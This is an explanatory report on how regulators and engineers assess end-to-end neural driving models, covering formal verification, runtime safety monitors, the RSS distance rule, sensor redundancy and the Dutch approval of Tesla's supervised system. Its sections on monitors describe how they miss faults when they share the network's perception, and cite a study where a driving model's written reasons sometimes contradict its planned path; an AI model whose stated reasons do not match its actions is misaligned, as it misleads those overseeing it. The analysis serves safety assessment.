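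For very small networks, engineers can sometimes prove that a particular fault is absent. Guy Katz and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each of its networks had 300 internal units and a handful of inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The team could write a rule about those numbers and have a program either prove that the network always satisfied it or find a case where it didn't. A camera network has millions of inputs, and nobody can write down which combinations of brightness values are a pedestrian, so engineers would have no precise rule to prove even with unlimited computing power.

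A more modest approach is to measure how much inspectors miss. In the early 1970s the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed planting known errors in a program before a review. The estimate is

real faults in total ≈ real faults found × planted faults ÷ planted faults found

Suppose a company secretly trains 20 faults into copies of its driving model, such as ignoring people in yellow coats, and an outside team finds 15 of them. If the team also finds six faults that nobody planted, and those are likewise three quarters of the total, the model has about eight natural faults and two are still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones, which is doubtful, and a company might be tempted to plant easy ones. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for a driving model, so a certifier who receives a clean inspection report has no figure for how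 often inspectors miss faults.

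## Can checks around the network make up for not understanding it?

Since an inspection can miss faults in a network, an assessor might try to certify the checks around it instead. The network stays opaque, but its only output is a proposed path. A runtime monitor small enough for engineers to read in full checks each proposal and can reject it. If the monitor works and the car does something safe after a rejection, a bad proposal causes no harm, however the network produced it.

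The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Its original purpose was to let engineers safely try out new and complicated controllers on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

### One control cycle

Suppose a self-driving car follows another car at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), and its software repeats the following cycle ten times a second. The network takes in the latest camera images and outputs a path and speeds for the next few seconds. The monitor uses this plan and the position and speed of the car ahead to calculate whether the self-driving car could still stop in time if the car ahead braked hard. If it could, the plan goes to the steering, throttle and brakes. If not, the monitor discards the plan and gives control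 to the safe controller.

The simplest safe controller brakes in its lane. That is usually sensible in a city, but on a motorway the driver behind may not stop in time, and on a level crossing it could leave the car on the tracks. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a controller that instead looks for a recovery path and applies the same kind of check to it as to the network's own suggestions. If it finds no acceptable path, the car brakes, and this braking doesn't have to pass the check. So when everything else has failed, the car relies on a manoeuvre that carries less assurance than a verified path.

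The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the vehicle is safe and stable. If one good suggestion from the network were enough, control might alternate between the network and the safe controller several times a second.

Checking can take little computing time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports a test of a safety monitor on a physical prototype driven by a network that had learned to copy a person. The monitor used less than 0.1% of each 50-millisecond control period on average, and under 10% at worst. However, it looked ahead a fixed number of steps, and the ten chosen in simulation were too few to guarantee safety on the real vehicle, so the researchers used twelve. A monitor that passes in simulation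 therefore also needs testing on a real vehicle.

### A rule for the following distance

The monitor needs a precise rule for what counts as safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye. Their rule for following another car gives a minimum gap:

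d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2b₂)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the self-driving car, which is behind | 20 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the self-driving car | 0.5 s |
| a | The most it might accelerate during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b₁ | The least it will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
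| b₂ | The most the car ahead will brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms are the distance the self-driving car covers before it starts to brake, pessimistically assuming it is still speeding up. The third is its braking distance. The last is the braking distance of the car ahead, which the formula subtracts because that car also moves forward before it stops. In the example this gives 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

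When the gap falls below d, the self-driving car has the response time ρ to react. After that, it must brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes is short. The gap must fall below d before it can reach zero. When it first falls below d, the gap is still just long enough for the car behind to stop, even if the car ahead brakes at its limit. So if the car behind responds as required, either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops without a crash. The same argument applies to every later dangerous moment in the drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rule in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and proved that the rule prevents collisions in the direction of travel.

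The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to a driving model with 250,000 weights or ten billion, before and after retraining, as long as something forces the car to respond as the rule requires. This is attractive to an assessor who has to review several updates a year.

It also depends on the numbers in the table. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the last term disappears and the safe gap becomes 68 metres. A car 43 metres behind that braked at 4 m/s² would hit the wreck at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. It would stop in time if it braked at 8 m/s², but it may not be able to brake that hard on a wet road.

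Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger b₂ makes the proof apply to more situations but also makes the car drive more cautiously. With an infinite b₂, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. They want regulators to set the values. At 72 km/h, 43 metres is already a gap of more than two seconds, and human drivers will often pull into a gap that size.

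The rules also cover sideways movement, right of way and hidden road users, but they guarantee only that the car won't cause a crash. Other drivers can still hit it. The guarantee is weaker for hidden pedestrians, because the car is allowed to assume that nobody will come out from behind a parked vehicle faster than some reasonable speed. Without that assumption, it would have to crawl past every parked van. If a pedestrian ran out faster than the assumed speed, the car could hit them while following the rules.

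### The monitor has to see the road

The formula needs the distance to the car ahead and the speed of both cars. The self-driving car can measure its own speed, but it has to estimate the other values from cameras, radar or lidar, usually with another neural network. If that network misses a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path that hits her, even though its calculations are correct.

The risk can be written as

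harm per mile = q × m + f × h

where q is the number of dangerous plans per mile, m is the share of them that the monitor lets through, f is the number of false alarms per mile, and h is the chance that needless braking hurts someone. (This leaves out cases where the safe controller itself fails.)

Suppose the network makes a dangerous plan once every 10,000 miles and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these, so that one gets through every 10 million miles. This calculation requires the monitor's miss rate *when the network has also failed*. If both rely on the same list of detected objects, and half of the network's dangerous plans occur because a pedestrian is missing from that list, the monitor will miss at least half of the dangerous plans. One then gets through at least every 20,000 miles on average. A company that tested the monitor separately, by giving it bad plans along with correct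 object positions, could honestly report a miss rate of one in 1,000 when the true rate was at least 500 times higher.

False alarms can also injure people. If the monitor brakes needlessly once every 1,000 miles and one in 10,000 of those stops injures someone, false alarms add one injury every 10 million miles, the same rate as dangerous plans in the good case.

A monitor can also enforce only the rules somebody wrote. A rule about keeping a safe distance would have let Waymo's cars pass the stopped school buses in Austin, because nothing was in the way. Engineers can add a rule about school buses, but the monitor then has to recognise a bus with its red lights flashing.

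### Two channels that fail together

Defenders of monitors reply that the car can have separate sensor channels, so that one detects what another misses. If each of two channels misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss in the same encounter once in 100 million.

This depends heavily on the channels failing independently. Suppose each channel is as reliable as before, but 1% of its failures are shared because the same fog or odd-looking object defeats both. They then fail together about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

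Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this kind of argument to avoid a billion hours of test driving. They want dangerous sensing errors to occur less than once in a billion hours. Their design has three sensing systems and treats a situation as safe if at least two of them do. If each system misses a danger at most with probability p per hour, and raises a false alarm at most with probability p, the chance that the majority makes either error is at most

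6cp²

Here c measures how much the systems' failures depend on each other. It is 1 if they fail independently, and 100 in the example with 1% shared failures. If p is one in 100,000, the result is 0.6 errors in a billion hours when c is 1, which meets the target, and 60 when c is 100.

They give a physical reason to expect a low c. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera has the opposite problem. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but they think the camera will tend to miss objects and the lidar will tend to report ones that aren't there. This argument is reasonable for weather but less convincing for unfamiliar objects, because each channel normally ends in a trained network. If neither network had a fallen power cable in its training data, both might miss one in perfect visibility. Separate sensors also don't give separate channels if one network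 merges their data, as Waymo's network for quick reactions does.

It is hard to establish by measurement that two channels fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that they fail together less than once in 100 million encounters, a tester would need 300 million encounters without a joint failure, and the argument from independence was supposed to make such a test unnecessary. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability.

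At lower levels, checks around the network can make up for not understanding it. By 1986, aircraft and railway engineers were already running two separately written programs side by side, hoping they wouldn't make the same mistake. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to judge from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random cases.

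Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students hadn't copied each other, and programs from different universities shared failures, as did programs from the same one. The students made similar mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers.

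Redundancy still helped a lot. The published counts imply that a single program failed about 700 times in the million cases on average, while two programs picked at random failed together about 13 times. But multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes that the programs fail independently, would have predicted fewer than one joint failure and badly overstated the pair's reliability.

Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications, and their programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of making inaccurate statements. For cars, the main consequence of the finding is that a maker claiming its channels are independent has to give evidence, and using different teams or suppliers is not enough.

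### Monitors on end-to-end models

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor and a safe controller to three end-to-end models, including UniAD and VAD. The monitor uses a separate network to locate surrounding objects from the camera pictures. It then predicts where everything will be over the next three seconds and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and cars that have stalled. If a check fails, the safe controller, a hand-written program, takes over, steering round obstacles and setting the speed. The model gets control back after a run of clean checks.

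They tested it on 220 hazardous routes in the CARLA simulator, first with the camera network and then with exact positions from the simulator.

| Average over the three models | Positions from cameras | Exact positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in collisions per kilometre | 51% | 57% |
| Fall in stop-signal violations | 51% | 100% |
| Fall in stalling | 75% | 83% |
| Takeovers that were necessary | 64% | 69% |
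| Violations the monitor anticipated | 94% | 97% |

(The last two rows also include 20 longer routes.)

Stop-signal violations disappeared with exact positions, but half of them remained with cameras. Even with perfect knowledge of the road, 43% of collisions remained, so better sensors alone wouldn't prevent those. Some probably came from wrong predictions of how others would move or from the limits of the safe controller, and in some the other driver may have been at fault.

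The check cut UniAD's collisions from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre and raised the share of routes it completed without a violation from 14% to 40%. The routes are full of staged hazards, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary roads. The gains are large, but UniAD performed poorly to begin with, and an assessor could hardly treat a check that leaves almost half the collisions as a substitute for a good driving model.

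Wang and colleagues also give a formal guarantee of safety, but it assumes accurate perception. The safe controller's speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road. Argus could also respond too slowly. On their computers UniAD needed 0.53 seconds per plan, and in the best setting Argus took over only after several suspicious plans. Four plans would take 2.1 seconds. A simulator can pause while the software runs, but on a road a response time that long would raise the RSS distance in the earlier example from 43 metres to about 110.

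*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) tests a Simplex monitor with a safe controller that receives a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users from the simulator. A safe controller in a real car is not guaranteed to have either.

### False alarms

More than a third of the takeovers in the Argus tests were unnecessary. Wang and colleagues varied the monitor's settings on ten routes to see how far they could reduce this share. When the monitor took over after a single suspicious plan, it missed no violations, but 70% of its takeovers were unnecessary. When it required about eight of the last ten plans to be suspicious, it missed half of the violations. Ten routes are too few for precise figures, but they show a clear trade-off, since waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but leaves less distance to brake.

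*LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor that classifies a network's internal values. In 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving, it wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames. Filtering the signal over time cut this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds of false alarms. *EvoEye* (2026) compares monitors at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. At ten checks a second, a 1% rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Such rates may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the car a little more cautious, but passengers would not accept a car that braked hard each time.

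Another kind of monitor uses the reasons that some models write before they plan. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked whether the planned path matched the text in 150 outputs of Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. People first judged the texts and found a third unreliable, mostly because the texts described something that wasn't in the scene. Only 16 of 42 texts about changing lanes were reliable. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 didn't match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

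A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, and the best of the automatic monitors caught most of the unsafe mismatches. But Yu and colleagues report that false alarms were common, and two unsafe paths matched their texts. People also had to remove the unreliable texts first, which the monitor cannot yet do. In a car, if the text described a clear lane that wasn't there and the planned path led into it, the two would match.

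Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, still list runtime safety assurance among its open problems.

### Proofs about the network itself

Since perception is the weak point, engineers also want to prove properties of the perception network, but its size is the first obstacle. In the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex checked, each of the 300 internal units can be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Reluplex avoids trying most of them, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

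If every pixel lies within known limits, newer tools can calculate limits for each value in the first layer, then the next, and so on to the output. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which has won the annual competition for such tools several times, can handle image networks with millions of weights this way, but the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 has ten billion.

What these tools prove about pictures is also quite narrow. A typical result is that the network gives the same answer for a picture x and for every picture x′ in which

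|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where ε is a small change in brightness. This rules out an error caused by slight noise in that one picture. It doesn't cover the same pedestrian standing half a metre further left, because moving her changes thousands of pixels by far more than ε.

Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford University found a partial way round this in 2021, for a network that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. They trained a second network to draw the camera picture from the aircraft's position and heading, and joined the two. The combined network had only a few inputs, all with a plain meaning, so the team could check whether the aircraft would stay on the runway. The pictures were only 8 by 16 pixels, and the proof covers only pictures that the second network can draw. To do the same for a city street, engineers would need a network that could draw every vehicle, person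 and kind of weather the car might meet, and would have to show that it left nothing out.

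## What do regulators require, and what have they approved?

Regulators have acted without waiting for proofs of that kind. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which runs on an end-to-end driving model. On 24 June a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for cars that drive without supervision. Nothing published about either decision suggests that it depended on anyone interpreting a neural network.

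### One set of rules under two treaties

The forum, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the same technical requirements twice because the main car markets belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 applies them under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China never joined that agreement. They belong to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains the requirements under it.

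CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on the rules, all in favour. The minutes in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) list twelve parties in favour of the 1998 version, including the United States, China and the European Union, and three abstentions.

Both versions cover Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At Level 3, a driver may look away from the road but has to take over when the car signals. The rules don't cover driver assistance, including the system RDW approved.

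After the vote, the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the Regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving (2026) expected the Regulation to enter into force within about a month of its July article, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, but that conflicts with the official notice.

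The version under the 1998 Agreement entered a global registry on the day of the vote, but it binds carmakers in a country only once that country writes it into law. Countries that voted for it must put it through their own rule-making process, but they can still decide against adopting it at the end.

### What the maker has to show

A traditional vehicle rule sets a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance from a given speed. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the new rules rely more on the maker's management, its safety case and later monitoring than on pass/fail tests (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft set no single performance figure.

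The car has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That standard is higher than the human average, which includes drunk and reckless drivers. It is also vaguer, because nobody publishes a crash rate for competent and careful drivers. One authority could reasonably accept a company's estimate of that rate and another could reject it.

A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for keeping its product safe. It specifies who can approve a release, how engineers look for hazards, and how crash reports reach the people who retrain the network. Auditors can check all this without understanding the network. If a company retrained its model on 5,000 clips of people stepping out from beside vans, an auditor could ask who chose the clips, which older tests the team reran, and who had the power to stop the release. These questions are useful, but a company can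 answer them all well and still train a network that learns a dangerous shortcut.

The rules combine tests in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* reports that no single method is enough. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that the maker also has to show that its test tools are credible. For example, if a simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 12.1 metres and the real one needs 12.9, the engineers have to know about the difference and allow for it in every simulated result that depends on braking.

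Simulated braking is relatively easy to compare with real braking. For a camera-based model, engineers also need to know whether it reacts to a rendered pedestrian as it does to a real one. Its reactions could differ even if the simulator gets every stopping distance right.

The safety case organizes the evidence into claims, arguments and supporting results. Under the 1958 agreement, an approval authority examines it before the car goes on sale. Countries that use the 1998 version can review it differently, for instance by having makers certify their own cars and show the documents on request.

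Under this format, an end-to-end driving model can be approved because its maker can offer test results where there is no individual component it can cite as evidence. Geoffrey Hinton's view that regulators should judge performance has largely prevailed here. An assessor can still reject a case if the results don't support the claim, and the maker of an opaque model may find it hard to respond except with more testing.

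### Watching for trouble after approval

Under in-service monitoring, the maker keeps measuring how its cars drive and reports safety-related incidents and system failures. This partly addresses the objection that roads change after a test. It also means some evidence about rare failures will come from customers' journeys.

Crash data accumulates slowly, so regulators are looking for measurable warnings that come earlier. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised in the GlobalAutoRegs index of regulators' working papers, tested several on an American data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision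 scored 0.832.

Those recordings are of human drivers, and a network that fails in an unfamiliar way may give no such warning. Waymo's cars could illegally pass a stopped school bus with plenty of room on every side, and the distance measure would not detect a problem, so monitoring has to include rule violations too.

### Nothing specific to end-to-end models yet

UNECE's summary of the global regulation lists requirements for safety management, testing, a safety case and monitoring, but none to explain why a car made a particular manoeuvre. Cars must record safety-relevant data, which will help investigators reconstruct what happened before a crash. With an opaque model, though, investigators could have a complete recording of the inputs and the braking and still not know why the car braked late.

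The draft contained a statement on artificial intelligence, which the supplier and carmaker associations CLEPA and OICA asked in December 2025 to have made clearer (*ADS*, 2025). Governments also haven't settled how the rules should treat end-to-end systems. Japan proposed considering the question in October 2026, more than three months after the vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper lists three concerns about the systems' black-box nature: people can see little of how the model decides, engineers may be unable to reproduce a result, and accident investigators may be unable to find the root cause.

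Japan suggested listing the issues, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the text. It did not propose a ban or a specific test. The forum has extended the working group's mandate for three years, so if a maker applies in early 2027, regulators will probably judge its network under the same rules as any other driving software.

The Netherlands took a different approach the same month, proposing an "AI Management System" under which authorities would regulate how a company handles its data, develops and tests its models, and controls changes. One claimed advantage is that authorities would not have to approve a model again after each update, which would save a lot of work. This is also the weakest part of the proposal, because even a well-run company can easily miss a side effect of retraining.

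The forum had taken a more cautious position in UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which recommends that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions without recertification. Applying this recommendation requires deciding what counts as a significant modification in a network with billions of weights.

Authorities may also lack the expertise to audit such companies. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal to set up an expert group, states that authorities and their technical services have no frame of reference for auditing how makers develop AI for safety-critical functions. A guidance document on the new rules is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That is about two months after the Regulation should take effect. Britain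 has pointed out that some of the Regulation's requirements have no matching provision on how to assess them.

### Four national approaches

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, and no federal standard tests how well software drives. In August 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox needed an exemption to demonstrate a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, because the standards were written for vehicles with human drivers. A company that installs a new neural network in a car with ordinary controls needs no such exemption from the federal regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA does require companies to report certain crashes, and some states require their own permits. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* began a revision of the agency's voluntary guidance, last issued in 2017. Planned chapters include safety cases and safety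 management, and comments are open until July 2027. NHTSA (2026) also asked the public about the draft UN rules and how they might relate to future US action.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation to ordinary type approval. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the system's driving errors. The Act makes it an offence for the company to withhold or falsify safety information. It also lets the government appoint inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. None of this requires an interpretable model, but a company that knew about a hidden fault and didn't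 disclose it would risk prosecution. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

China requires government approval before a vehicle is sold and has allowed automated driving through pilot schemes. In December 2025 its industry ministry cleared the first two Level 3 models, one from Changan for certain roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox for certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. According to UNECE, Chinese officials told the UN working party in January 2026 that their national regulation builds on the draft UN text and adds more detailed provisions. More detailed rules give inspectors something definite to check, but they can also encourage makers to tune their networks to the listed situations.

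The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and it treats AI in the safety components of many products as high-risk. For cars, however, the Act leaves these requirements to vehicle law, and the European Commission only has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which require performance tests, a safety management system, and documents showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A maker therefore can't fail type approval today merely because its network breaches the AI Act's transparency article.

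### What the industry standards ask about interpretability

Engineers who build a safety case for a neural network can draw on ISO/PAS 8800 as well as ISO 26262. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI, check that the training and test data match them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It lists explainability as one of several properties, such as robustness, that can support this argument, but it sets no minimum level of explainability for a network.

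UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Its lead author was Philip Koopman, who proposed surrounding hard-to-certify driving functions with simpler checks. The standard contains long lists of hazards and mistakes that a safety case must address, including those that come with machine learning, and it calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles. A developer may use a network that nobody can interpret, provided the safety case holds up without an explanation of how the network works.

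Both standards require less than Rudin wanted, but a good crash rate isn't enough to meet them. A developer using either one must explain why its tests are the right ones, as well as report that the car passed them. Carmakers don't have to follow either standard unless a law or contract requires it, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same network.

### How Tesla's system reached Dutch roads

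European law requires approval before sale, but Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation provides a route for new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. The maker has to explain why the technology doesn't fit, describe its effects on safety, and present test results proving that it provides at least the same level of safety as those rules. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid at first only in its own country.

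Tesla combined this exemption with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance that steers and brakes under supervision. Tesla said in November 2025 that it needed the exemption for behaviour the rules did not yet cover, such as automatic lane changes while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The exemption was therefore needed because of what the car does, not because a neural network decides when to do it. According to RDW, Ford had used the same article for hands-off motorway driving.

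RDW examined the system for more than eighteen months. After Tesla publicly mentioned its application, RDW confirmed that it planned for Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February 2026. It approved the system that April. Electrek (2026) reports that testing included over 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios. Tesla's documents covered more than 400 requirements.

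RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, distinguishes the authority's own work from Tesla's. RDW made more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. It reports over 3,000 hours of testing and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. It also checked how Tesla collected its data, and RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

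This was a substantial examination of how the car behaves, but RDW doesn't mention examining the network's internal features. Its inspectors may have seen confidential technical details, though the public reasons for the approval don't depend on them.

Approval applies to a defined version of the system, software 2026.3.6 according to The Next Web (2026). Tesla must clear any changes with RDW before sending them to customers' cars. American owners can receive an update that no official has reviewed, and RDW warns that the European and American versions are not comparable. This difference will matter soon, because Elon Musk has announced a version 15 with ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. That should be considered a new driving model, and kilometres driven on the old one would count towards its approval only to the extent that RDW has reason to think the new one is no worse.

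### The driver in the approval

The car can steer, brake and follow a route while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver remains legally responsible and must be ready to take over at once. Sensors check whether her eyes are on the road and her hands are available. If she seems inattentive, the car warns her. If she keeps ignoring the warnings, it temporarily locks her out of the system.

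In its first explanation, RDW wrote that strict monitoring of the driver makes the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In the June version, RDW called it "at least as safe as" them, a weaker claim that is closer to the legal test of equivalence. RDW based both claims on the driver's attention.

Driver monitoring is hard to judge from outside. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit group in Brussels, asked how the car decides that the driver's hands are available and whether it expects one hand or both. It also asked for evidence of a benefit beyond the automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping that new European cars must already have. That comparison is fair because a driver who switches the system off still has those features.

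Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that an American congressman asked NHTSA in September whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The films of sleeping drivers show how far some people will trust a car that usually drives well, but they don't show how the European version performs.

### The dispute over Tesla's figures

In June 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had overstated its safety data when seeking approval. The Dutch regulator replied that Tesla had not given it misleading data, which the infrastructure minister had also said, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*.

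In its defence, RDW says it compared test vehicles using the system in Europe against the newest Teslas driven without it, not against the average car. This removes one big source of error, because a new Tesla has better brakes and crash protection than most cars on the road.

It doesn't remove all of them. Paid testers are likely to watch a car more carefully than owners do. The test vehicles may also have been driven on different roads or at different times of day. If RDW corrected for these differences, it has not said how.

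The 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) are also too few to establish a lower injury rate. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, ordinary drivers would cause about 0.9 injuries over that distance, so a system exactly as dangerous as they are would have had roughly a 42% chance of causing none. A comparison of more frequent events, such as hard braking or near-misses, could still be informative, but in its explanation RDW doesn't name the events it counted.

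The record after approval is larger. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. At the same American rate, human drivers would have injured eleven or twelve people over that distance. RDW doesn't define "relevant". If the word covers every injury, the record is good evidence that these cars and their drivers were doing well together, but the evidence is much weaker if it covers only serious crashes in which RDW found the system at fault. Under either definition, the distance is too short to assess the risk of death, since average drivers would have caused only about 0.16 deaths over it.

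The public can't settle the dispute because it can't see the safety file. RDW explains that makers share commercially sensitive information during an approval, and Popa reports that Tesla asked for the file to stay confidential. A company has a legitimate reason to protect its source code and training methods, but it is harder to see why a table of crashes, kilometres and road types should be secret. Publishing that table would let outside researchers check the comparison without learning how the network works.

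RDW has at least tightened its supervision. Tesla must report monthly instead of yearly, and RDW can investigate or impose measures if the figures get worse.

### A lower speed margin and a European vote

The approved system could at first exceed a speed limit by up to 50%. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce this to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. At that speed, with firm braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops about 15 metres after the brakes engage, instead of 27.

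This episode suggests that certification is not mainly about the network. After eighteen months of tests, RDW approved a system that could drive at 75 in a 50 zone. The fault, if it was one, was in a setting that any official could read. Type approval also worked as intended, because Tesla needed RDW's consent even for a change that made the car more cautious.

According to RDW, the same set of changes renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and this name must now appear on the car's display and in its manual. Tesla had offered to rename it by early October, when Germany's transport minister backed quick approval across the EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). The old name, "Full Self-Driving", was a poor one because the system's approval depends on a person supervising it.

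For the system to be approved throughout the EU, RDW has to apply to the European Commission, and the member states then vote in a technical committee. Approval takes at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has nearly a fifth of the population, so its support helps a lot but isn't enough on its own. Countries can also accept the Dutch approval on their own territory before the vote. Traficom (2026), the Finnish authority, was examining this option in June and looking particularly at Finnish conditions, which is sensible because the system is camera-based and RDW approved it for use in the Netherlands.

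Critics also object to the procedure. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that the system appears to do more than even the coming revision of Regulation 171 would allow. This gives the other states a reason to want the evidence before they vote, but it is not a legal objection, because an exemption is meant for products that the rules don't yet cover. The vote had not taken place by 1 December 2026, when ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date.

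### The network, its behaviour, or the car with its driver

RDW certified a car with one version of its software, on condition that a driver supervises it. RDW based its decision on the car's measured behaviour. It did not certify the network as a safe driver, and it says that a vehicle with the system is not self-driving.

The driver's effect on the crash rate can be calculated in the same way as a runtime monitor's. If the network makes one mistake that would cause a crash every 10,000 kilometres, and the driver fails to catch one in 200 of these mistakes, the car would crash once every 2 million kilometres. With professional test drivers who miss only one in 1,000, it would crash once every 10 million kilometres, so the car would appear five times safer in testing than it is with customers.

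A better network doesn't guarantee a safer car either. If a new version makes such a mistake only once every 50,000 kilometres, but drivers grow so used to good driving that they miss one in 20, there will be a crash every million kilometres. Crashes will have doubled even though the network makes a fifth as many mistakes. All these figures are invented; nobody has published the real ones. RDW's monthly reports could reveal such a change if they cover driver attention as well as crash rates.

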